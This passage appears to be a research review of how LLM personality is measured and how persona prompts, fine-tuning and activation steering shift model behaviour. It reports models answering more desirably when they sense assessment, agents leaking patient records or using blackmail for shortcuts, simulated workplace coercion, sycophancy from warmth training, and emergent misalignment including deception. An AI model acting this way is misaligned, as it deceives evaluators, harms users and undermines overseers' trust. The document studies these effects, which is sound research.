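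A tendency that all models share could still affect their decisions, and researchers can test this by changing that tendency in one model. Response bias is less of a problem in this test because a constant bias cancels out when researchers subtract the score before the change from the score after it. The comparison is misleading only if the change also affects the bias, which researchers can check with a balanced questionnaire.

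### Answers that make a good impression

Reverse items don't protect against socially desirable responding, which is giving the answer that makes the best impression. Someone who wants to seem calm agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", just as a calm person would. In Meyer's equation, this appears as lower neuroticism with no response bias. A flattering Big Five profile could therefore pass every check described so far and still mainly reflect which answers people approve of.

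In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Salecha and Eichstaedt explain how they tested models for this. In some runs they asked each question in a new conversation, and in others they asked 20 questions or all 100 together. Once a conversation contained 20 questions, the answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait, with more extraversion and less neuroticism. Eichstaedt says this is because the models "catch on" to being assessed. If so, Meyer's method of asking each item in a new conversation would have reduced the effect, which may be another reason the trait estimates were so close to the midpoint.

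*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models had memorised the items of well-known questionnaires, knew the scoring rules and could choose answers to get a particular score. Most models showed signs of having seen the questionnaires before, which included the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad.

Psychologists study faking on personality tests by instructing people to fake their answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) applied this method to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles and answered a personality questionnaire twice as each persona, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. The paper measured the effect as the average change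 in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes across personas. With ordinary rating scales, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, by amounts comparable to those in studies of people.

The researchers also tried a format that makes faking harder. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was from 1 to 9, then paired statements about different traits whose ratings were at most 0.18 apart. The model had to indicate which of the two fitted better and by how much, but neither choice would make it look much better than the other. In this format, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

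Scores from the paired format matched the personas' profiles less closely than ratings did, although most of the correlations were still at least 0.50. Some of the difference may come from having less data, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

A model that fakes on request is following an instruction, so these results don't prove that models inflate their scores when nobody asks them to. Popa and colleagues came closer to testing whether they do. In their baseline prompt, they told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Their two "fake good" prompts gave no instructions on how to answer. One described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and the other described a court's review of whether a prisoner was ready to return to society.

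Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism in response, especially for the job, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy for the job. Mistral Large 3's psychopathy score was relatively high at baseline and fell substantially in both situations, so a few sentences of background would have led an assessor to quite different conclusions about that model.

Two "fake bad" prompts described situations in which dark traits might be an advantage, such as applying to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees. Most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism for this job, but the effects were less consistent overall. When the researchers then told the models outright to present themselves as ruthless, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most of them. Between 37% and 61% of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered in some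 of these conditions, probably because of its safety mechanisms, but the answers it did give changed as much as any other model's.

"Faking" may be the wrong word for some of this. A prompt about restructuring a company describes a role as well as an assessment, so a model that picks harsher options might be playing a tough manager rather than trying to impress anyone. The scores fit both explanations. Either way, a score measured with the baseline prompt may not hold once the model is given a job.

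### The missing five factors

The Big Five come from a pattern in how people answer personality questionnaires. Someone who says they are talkative will probably also say they enjoy company, but this reveals little about whether they keep their desk tidy. Factor analysis is used to find a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between items. In people, it typically yields five, and each item is strongly related to one of them and only weakly to the rest. If a model's answers don't have this structure, there is little reason to think its "agreeableness" score measures what it measures in people.

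Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire and checked whether the items formed the five groups found in people. With no persona in the prompt, the models' answers varied too little to analyse. To get more variation, they either assigned personas or fixed the answer to the first question and let the model continue, collecting 100 completed questionnaires per condition. None of the models produced five clean groups in any condition. GPT-4 partly separated forward from reverse items, but the other two mostly failed to do so.

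These are old models, but the much larger study by Zierahn and colleagues had a similar result. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. At that level, one trait score explains about 85% of the variance in another, so a profile of five numbers contains little more information than two. The shared dimension is plausibly social desirability, since instruction tuning moved the scores in the desirable direction. But general capability could also make the traits correlate, if better models are both less erratic and more polished.

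Language models have evidently learned how human traits go together, though. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict the same people's answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the correlations between scales found in people, but exaggerated them. When a prompt describes a person, models can use this knowledge to fill in the rest of the character, which would explain why Serapio-García and colleagues found such high agreement between questionnaires. A model answering questions about itself has no such description to work from.

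Models may still have a structure of their own that human questionnaires miss. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original items did not adequately cover what they were supposed to measure in a language model, although items adapted for models could. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave the items to each of 25 models 30 times and derived the factors from the answers.

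Five factors appeared, and they were nearly identical when Contreras repeated the analysis. Tucker's φ, which measures the similarity of two factors and equals 1 for a perfect match, was at least 0.957. The alphas were at least 0.93. Response bias alone could produce alphas that high, but a general tendency to agree would push all 300 items in the same direction, so it probably wouldn't produce five separate factors. Language models may well describe themselves consistently, although Contreras also found that these descriptions differed from what the models did.

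## Does giving a model a personality by prompt make its decisions more biased or harmful?

The simplest way to change a language model's traits is to add a persona prompt. Researchers give the model the same task under different personas and compare the results. The model's parameters stay the same, so a consistent difference must come from the persona prompt.

The adjective-based personas in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* list the adjectives for one end of a trait, each preceded by "extremely". The character low in conscientiousness is "extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible", and also lazy, negligent and careless. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, instead described how a character typically behaves. They used HEXACO, a six-trait model that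 adds honesty-humility to traits resembling the Big Five. Their character low in agreeableness holds grudges, criticises other people's shortcomings, is stubborn and angers easily.

Both teams checked their prompts by giving the prompted models a personality questionnaire, and the scores moved as intended. This check proves little, because a model told it is extremely messy can disagree with an item about tidiness just by repeating the prompt. The model's behavior in tasks that the prompt doesn't mention is more informative.

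### Toxic text and social bias

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. To measure social bias, they used 29,246 multiple-choice questions about people from two different groups. The text never contains enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is:

S = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × n_biased / n_answered − 1)

Here n_biased is the number of answers that fit the stereotype, and n_answered is the number of answers other than "unknown". The score runs from −100% (every answer goes against the stereotype) to 100% (every answer fits it). A model that answers "unknown" 90% of the time and picks the stereotype in three quarters of the remaining cases scores 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%.

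To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 1,199 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The table shows the average bias score and the average toxicity, both in per cent:

| Persona | Bias: GPT-4o-mini | Bias: Llama | Bias: Qwen | Toxicity: GPT-4o-mini | Toxicity: Llama | Toxicity: Qwen |
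| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.55 | 1.50 | −0.07 | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
| High agreeableness | 0.54 | 1.54 | −0.36 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Low agreeableness | 3.39 | 6.41 | 1.85 | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| High honesty-humility | 0.72 | 1.50 | −0.17 | 8.3 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| Low honesty-humility | 2.49 | 2.72 | −0.39 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 18.1 |

Of the 12 personas, the one low in agreeableness had the highest bias and toxicity in all three models. It raised toxicity by about 14 points on average, but social bias by only about 3. Some effects on particular groups were larger. Llama's bias score on disability questions, for example, rose from 6.0 to 15.9. But it also rose to 12.6 with the persona high in honesty-humility and to 14.8 with the one high in openness, although neither description suggests prejudice.

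The persona low in honesty-humility made the models flatter people. In a separate test with neutral openings, the share of clearly positive continuations rose from 22–35% to 86–94%. The prompt described a person who "flatters others to get what you want", so the models were following the prompt. The flattery also lowered the toxicity scores in the table.

Nine of the 12 personas, including both the extraverted and the introverted one, led to less toxic text in all three models than with no persona. Since opposite personas both lowered toxicity, adding almost any character description seems to make the text less toxic. It is therefore better to compare opposite personas with each other than with no persona. Average toxicity still differed greatly between the low-agreeableness persona (33.8%) and the high-agreeableness one (8.7%).

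### Cognitive biases

He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, gave Big Five personas to four models and tested them for eight biases. In the anchoring test, the model acted as a college admissions officer. It saw one student's profile with a decision to admit or reject, then decided on a second student. The score is the effect of the first decision on the second student's acceptance rate, so 0 means no anchoring:

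| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.112 | 0.008 | −0.243 | 0.059 |
| Extraversion | 0.183 | 0.078 | −0.209 | 0.048 |
| Agreeableness | 0.338 | 0.114 | −0.260 | 0.023 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.101 | 0.011 | −0.202 | 0.371 |
| Neuroticism | 0.097 | 0.041 | −0.227 | 0.840 |

Prompting for agreeableness tripled anchoring in GPT-4o but reduced it in the smaller Llama model. Prompting for neuroticism made that Llama model extremely prone to anchoring but had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

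Another test measured how much more willing a model was to take risks when the options were framed as losses instead of gains. All five personas increased this framing effect in GPT-4o, from 0.04 to between 0.17 and 0.34, and all five reduced it in GPT-4o-mini, from 0.54 to between 0.35 and 0.44. As with toxicity, having a persona seems to have mattered more than which trait the persona had.

Two of the eight biases hardly appeared. None of the models showed much sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because of money already spent. The one test of social bias compared how often the models called otherwise identical male and female students good at maths. With the normal personas, the two rates never differed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

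He and Liu also reversed each persona, expecting the opposite effect, but often didn't find it. For instance, GPT-4o-mini reacted strongly to decoys, which are inferior options that make another option look better or worse. All five personas reduced this reaction, and so did all five reversed ones. But some of the published figures for reversed personas can't be right. He and Liu define a reduction in bias as the size of the original bias minus the size of the new one, so the reduction can't exceed the original bias. Yet one table lists a reduction of 161 percentage points from an original bias of 4.

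He and Liu's data show that a persona prompt can change a model's cognitive biases a great deal, but that no trait makes models in general more or less biased. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that personality systematically shapes cognitive bias, with large differences between models.

### Scores on safety benchmarks

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* tested five models, including GPT-4.1, on multiple-choice benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, ETHICS contains questions about right and wrong, and MMLU tests general knowledge. These were the main changes compared with a neutral prompt:

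| Persona | Test | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low conscientiousness | Safety tests | −20 to −40 |
| High conscientiousness | ETHICS, questions about duties | +3.5 (GPT-4.1), +6.9 (Llama 3 70B) |
| High extraversion | TruthfulQA | −4.6 (GPT-4.1), −6.8 (Llama 4), −9.4 (Llama 3) |
| High neuroticism | ETHICS, everyday morality | −10.5 (Llama 3 70B) |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism | ETHICS, everyday morality | −26.4 (GPT-4.1), −22.0 (Llama 3 70B) |

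Low conscientiousness had the largest effect, but this result is also the hardest to interpret. It substantially lowered MMLU scores as well, as one would expect of a lazy and careless character, and ETHICS scores don't distinguish careless mistakes from bad moral judgements. The researchers also count lower WMDP scores as a loss of safety, but WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons, so a model that scores lower is, if anything, less dangerous.

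The persona that combined three traits is better evidence because it lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points, whereas carelessness alone would have lowered both kinds of score. But this persona was also low in conscientiousness, and it is unclear why adding two more traits would have protected the models' general knowledge. The researchers used only one style of prompt and warn that small changes in wording can shift results considerably.

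### Games and negotiation

Economic games are a little closer to real decisions than ethics tests are, because each choice affects another player's payoff. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If they reject it, neither player gets anything.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, had 17 open models play a game in which a proposer either offers an even split of €40 or keeps €32 and offers €8. They wrote five personas of increasing selfishness based on the "dark factor", which is what antisocial traits such as psychopathy and narcissism have in common. The least selfish persona puts fairness and cooperation first, and the most selfish one ruthlessly pursues its own interests. Proposers offered an even split 91% of the time with the least selfish persona and 17% with the most selfish.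 Among people grouped by their dark-factor scores, the rate fell from 90% in the lowest group to 34% in the highest. All 17 models changed in the same direction.

Responders changed much less. They accepted the €8 offer 69% of the time with the least selfish persona, 92% with the middle one and 75% with the most selfish. Their explanations changed far more than their choices, shifting from fairness to gain. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed how responders reasoned but not what they did. A simpler explanation is that selfish and cooperative players both have a reason to accept. A selfish player prefers €8 to nothing, and a cooperative one may not want to leave both players with nothing.

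In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which Sakai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play it repeatedly. They set each Big Five trait in turn to its minimum or maximum. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect on cooperation. No persona led to clearly exploitative play, which the researchers think may be due to safety training.

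The same persona can be more visible in one situation than in another. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, used identical Big Five prompts in small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. A language model rated each speaker's personality from the transcript. The ratings of personas high and low in a trait differed clearly in small talk and the joint decision, but less in the dispute and the sad conversation. Word choice hardly changed between situations, though. For example, the score for positive emotional language was 10.3 for agreeable speakers and 4.6 for disagreeable ones in both small talk and the dispute.

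### Agents with tools and colleagues

The most direct evidence about harmful actions comes from agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out a task. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in scenarios where nobody asks for anything harmful but a harmful shortcut is available. In one, an agent at an overwhelmed hospital can process patient records faster by sending them to an outside service. A second model judged whether the agent had done something risky, and it agreed with human judges in 95% of the cases they checked.

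The researchers gave GPT-4.1 eight harmless-sounding personas and ran each in 400 scenarios:

| Persona | Scenarios with a risky action |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20.00% |
| Risk-tolerant | 25.75% |
| Risk-averse | 17.00% |
| Puts itself first | 21.75% |
| Puts the public first | 17.00% |
| Short-term oriented | 20.00% |
| Long-term oriented | 17.25% |
| Flexible | 19.50% |
| Meticulous | 19.25% |

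The risk-tolerant agent took a risky action in 103 scenarios, compared with 68 for the risk-averse one. This difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but most of the other differences could be. Making the agent meticulous, a trait close to conscientiousness, had almost no effect, whereas changing conscientiousness lowered safety benchmark scores by 20 to 40 points. The benchmark prompts were much more extreme, and a careless character may fail tests without being more willing to leak records.

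The choice of model mattered more than the persona. Without any persona, the rate of risky actions among 21 models ranged from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for a small Qwen model. Chen and colleagues also found that the rate varied widely by type of harm. Across models, agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios that tested for it, but used blackmail in only 0.3%.

Personas had much larger effects in a study with more recent models. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a surgery department of seven agents discussing 20 real cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The reports about each patient were identical in every run, and only the prompts for the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy changed. The chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs with no persona, 93% with an autocratic persona and 2% with an avoidant one.

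These personas were rules of conduct, such as an instruction to rule quickly, so the model may simply have been following instructions. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that described only the chair's traits and motives, such as "anxious by temperament" for the avoidant chair, and didn't mention treatment, tests or families. With these descriptions, the autocratic effect was 57% as large as before and the avoidant effect 76% as large, which works out to immediate surgery in roughly 78% of autocratic runs and 15% of avoidant runs.

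The trait descriptions also led the autocratic chair to decide quickly and the avoidant chair to delay and seek extra tests. But they didn't make the autocratic chair ignore warning signs or drop the backup plan, or make the avoidant chair pass the decision to the family. The chairs still intended to operate eventually in at least 88% of cases, so most of their decisions were about timing. The study doesn't show which decisions were medically wrong. "Bias" here means a consistent shift away from what the chair does without a persona.

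Agents can behave harmfully without being given a nasty persona. In *Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, models in simulated workplaces took credit for others' work, formed coalitions and issued ultimatums without being told to coerce anyone. One model refused to help with coercion when its prompt stressed ethics, but drew up complete plans for it when told to be deferential. Deference sounds close to agreeableness, the trait that made text less toxic and play more cooperative in the experiments above. A compliant agent may therefore be pleasant to talk to and still do more harm when someone in charge wants something harmful.

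### Playing a part or copying a pattern

An obvious objection to these studies is that the models are following their prompts, which completely explains the result in several cases. For example, models flatter when prompted to act as a flatterer and make selfish offers when prompted to act as someone ruthless. When Ferraz and colleagues rewrote their prompts to explain what each level of selfishness implied for the payoffs, responders that had barely reacted to the personas began to accept offers more often as selfishness increased.

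Personality prompts seem to work better when they describe the target behaviour more closely. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared ways of making agents more or less willing to take risks in a foraging game. Big Five descriptions moved a fitted measure of risk-taking between 0.07 and 0.92, while more specific statements moved it between 0.00 and 1.35. The Big Five descriptions also unintentionally changed how the agents learned. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier study in which persona effects carried over from one story to another mainly when the description's words corresponded to actions.

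But the literal instructions don't explain all of the effects. Wang's description of a disagreeable person doesn't mention disability or nationality, and "anxious by temperament" is not an instruction for a surgeon to order more tests. The models filled in the rest from what they had learned about how such people behave. They are still playing a role, but a short description can have effects its writer didn't anticipate.

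A model may not even need a part to play. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B how other people had behaved and then asked for the models' own choices. They focused on loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains. The models could accept or reject coin tosses with a possible gain of $6 and possible losses from $2 to $7. The researchers calculated loss aversion, λ, from the largest loss a model accepted and the smallest it rejected:

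λ = (6 / smallest rejected loss + 6 / largest accepted loss) / 2

A model that accepts a loss of $4 but rejects one of $5 has a λ of (1.2 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.35. A λ of 1 means losses and gains count equally.

Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after it read that most people in an experiment had been loss averse, and about 0.94 after it read that most had been gain seeking. GPT-4o's average varied less, from about 1.07 after the gain-seeking report to between 1.22 and 1.26 after the loss-averse one. Whether the experiment supposedly had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

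In another experiment, the models read abstracts of real scientific papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after a paper reporting strong loss aversion, 1.04 after one reporting almost none, and 1.09 with no paper. The first paper described loss aversion as a disproportionate tendency, so the model copied something its source presented as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using *only* the information provided, which makes the result less convincing. The coin-toss experiment had no such instruction, so it is better evidence.

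Yechiam and Tarabeih's results show that a prompt describing behaviour can bias a model's decisions without assigning it a character or mentioning a trait. They didn't test personas, so their results don't show that copying explains the persona studies. Researchers could test how much the role matters by giving a model the same trait description as information about somebody else and checking whether its decisions still change.

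### A model without a persona

The persona studies apply directly to the many chatbots that companies give a character through a prompt. A model that passes its safety tests without a persona may do worse on them once a company makes it blunt or bold. The results may not extend to other ways of changing a trait. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that the persona that looks most dangerous under prompting can look safer than others under steering.

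Drawing conclusions about a model with no persona is much harder. The prompts push traits to extremes that few unprompted models are likely to reach, and we can't infer the effects of smaller differences from those of large ones. In the Ultimatum Game, the share of fair offers fell by 14 percentage points between the first and second levels of selfishness, but by 35 between the second and third.

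Wang's study also shows why an effect within one model needn't explain differences between models. Prompting for low agreeableness raised both toxicity and social bias in all three models. If agreeableness explained how the models differed without personas, the most toxic model should also have been the most biased, but Qwen was the most toxic and the least biased. Other differences between the models clearly outweighed any effect of agreeableness on at least one of the two measures, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

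Sakai and colleagues came closest to testing whether an unprompted model acts on its profile. They measured each model's Big Five scores and had it play the Prisoner's Dilemma, first without a persona and then with its own scores in the prompt. The models became more cooperative when given their scores. Part of the increase could come from having any personality description in the prompt, but if the scores had already described how the models played, adding them should have changed little. The profiles were therefore a poor guide to how the models played without the prompt.

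## Does changing a trait inside the model change what it does?

A persona prompt changes only the text a model works from. Researchers can also change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired reply, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply more probable. The change lasts, and it can affect conversations on topics the examples didn't cover.

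Steering changes the numbers a model computes as it processes text, without changing its parameters. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token. Steering replaces this list, h, at one layer with h + αv, where v is a fixed list of the same length, called a direction, and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α weakens it. The model returns to normal when the researchers stop adding v.

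Neither method gives the model a character description during the test, so the model can't simply be following one. But it is harder to know exactly what the researchers have changed.

### Training on questionnaire answers

Lulla and colleagues followed their study of 318 people with an experiment on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned the models on Dark Triad questionnaires filled in with the most extreme answers. The Machiavellian set had 36 items, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set up to 64, and a fourth set combined all three. They changed some items so that half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which kept the models from simply learning to agree. Four "light" sets had the opposite answers.

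The tests included the Short Dark Triad, which has no items in common with the training sets, and the 20 moral dilemmas and six deception scenarios that the human participants had faced. In half the dilemmas, harming someone serves a greater good. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify the harm. The last column counts lies in the three scenarios where lying pays:

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Accepts unjustified harm | Accepts harm for a greater good | Lies (out of 3) |
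| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 |

A few dozen questionnaire answers therefore changed how the models responded to quite different questions. The light sets lowered the Dark Triad scores.

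The training did not isolate one trait, though. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had trained. Training on narcissism raised psychopathy by 1.20 points and narcissism by 1.04. This may be because models have learned from human text that these traits go together. Hsu and colleagues, who found that models exaggerate the correlations between psychological scales, also looked at the models' internal activity. In large instruction-tuned models, the directions for different scales were related to each other much as the scales are in people. Models with a more pronounced version of this pattern exaggerated the correlations more (r = 0.68 across 14 models).

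The results on lying are weaker evidence than they appear. A model that answered at random would tell 1.5 lies out of 3, and all four dark versions came within 0.12 of that number. Lulla and colleagues report that fine-tuning made the models worse at following instructions, so some of the extra lies may be careless answers. The results on unjustified harm have the same weakness, since random answers would give 50% acceptance. The results on harm for a greater good are better evidence, because acceptance rose from near 50% to about 70%, further from chance. A new tendency to say yes could also produce that rise, but the balanced training sets make this less likely.

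Lulla and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models mirror antisocial people. For example, the narcissistic versions lied most, and lying was one of the predictors of narcissism in the human sample. But their narcissism regression had an R² of −0.09 on people it had not been fitted to, so guessing the average score for everyone would have been more accurate. The psychopathy regression did well, with an R² of 0.54, but it used two empathy scales, age and gender, and none of the behavioural tasks. So there was little link between traits and behaviour in the human sample for the models to mirror.

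### Warmth and accuracy

Many companies want their chatbots to be warm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on 1,617 real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies to sound warmer. GPT-4o was instructed to keep the replies' meaning and factual content.

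The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four, with increases of 4.9 percentage points for trivia, 5.4 for conspiracy theories, 8.4 for misconceptions and 8.6 for medicine. The overall estimate was 7.4 points. Ibrahim and colleagues report an increase of 10 to 30 points in their abstract, which is higher than these averages.

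The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" about the capital of France. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is called sycophancy.

Several checks support warmth as the cause. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and the resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the originals. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the overall effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before and, except for the smallest model, did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics tests.

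The sycophancy result is less surprising than the factual errors. Ibrahim and colleagues included "validating language" in their definition of warm style, so the training examples already somewhat resembled agreeing with the user. But the examples weren't designed to include false answers to trivia questions, and the warm models still got more of those questions wrong, even when the user had expressed no opinion.

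### From narrow training to broad misconduct

Training can change a model's conduct even when nobody is trying to train a trait. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Broad misconduct that results from narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

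*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes three competing explanations. Training may strengthen a misaligned persona already in the model, the model may infer intent or context from the examples, or the effect may come from the training process itself. The first is close to the idea of a trait, since one internal tendency would cause many kinds of misconduct. The evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them properly against each other.

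To make results comparable, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested all 104 versions for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Two language models judged the answers. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is:

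Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the behaviour now occurs every time. The average score over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. When the researchers trained the models on the same prompts with harmless answers, the scores stayed close to 0.

Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect lower ability rather than more harmful tendencies. The two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, changed least, but the training method applied to less of Qwen3.8's unusual network. Gemma 4 still scored 0.425 for deception. Since 46% to 70% of the models' answers were already deceptive before training, that is an increase of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

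The eight behaviours partly rise together, as we would expect if a single misaligned persona were behind them, but a single "misalignment trait" would leave out much of the variation, especially in deception. Scores on the usual test of emergent misalignment, which asks eight open-ended questions, explained about 60% of the variation in the models' behaviour profiles. They explained 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on this test. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

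### Directions that stand for traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activity that researchers associate with a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they obtain one from a description of the trait in ordinary language. They collect the model's activity while it expresses the trait and while it doesn't, then subtract the averages:

v = (mean activity with the trait) − (mean activity without it)

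Researchers can use the direction v to monitor a model, by measuring how far its activity lies along v, or to steer it. They can also use v to suppress an unwanted trait that fine-tuning has introduced.

A direction that works well for monitoring a trait may work poorly for steering it, because the direction can track the trait without controlling it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Frising and Balcells in which Big Five directions worked well for detecting traits but less well for changing them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering worked well for most safety-related behaviours but made results worse for psychopathy in a Llama model.

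In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a model along the same direction changes both what it says about itself and what it does. They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games, one played by turning over cards and the other by pumping up a balloon, in which a player decides how far to go for a bigger reward at the risk of losing it. They measured self-reports with a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire about risky activities.

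They built directions from three kinds of material: descriptions of a person's traits, instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game, and the model's own choices in a game. As a control, they also steered with random directions, since pushing a model's activity in any direction can change its answers a little. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions:

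| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed self-reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| Instructions for a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |

Steering with trait descriptions, including a persona vector for risk-taking, made the models describe themselves as greater risk-takers but did not make them play more riskily, even when the steering was stronger. Steering with instructions seemed to affect both self-description and play, but the instructions also contained cues such as "as many cards as possible". Removing the part of the direction that matched such cues left only 32% of its effect on behaviour.

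Directions derived from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game, so they hardly represent a general trait. By combining directions, Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model describe itself as more cautious on the questionnaire while it took more risks.

These were small models making single decisions, and self-description and behavior may be more closely linked in larger ones. Training may also create a link that steering doesn't. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on risky choices began to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

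### Dark features in a Llama model

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, seem to have found directions that change both self-reports and behaviour. They steered Llama 3.3 70B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A language model labelled each feature after seeing the kind of text that activates it.

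The researchers selected features in two ways. They had the model respond to 140 Dark Triad items both as a manipulative character and as a kind one, and picked the three features whose activity differed most between the two characters. These had labels such as "manipulation and control". For comparison, they also searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and took the three best matches. The two sets had no features in common.

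They tested the steered model with the Short Dark Triad, the moral dilemmas and 12 new vignettes about situations such as a colleague's mistake. They ran each test five times:

| Condition | Short Dark Triad (1 to 5) | Vignettes (1 to 5) | Accepts unjustified harm | Accepts harm for a greater good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Features found by contrast | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
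| Same features, weakened | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Features found by label | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian persona prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

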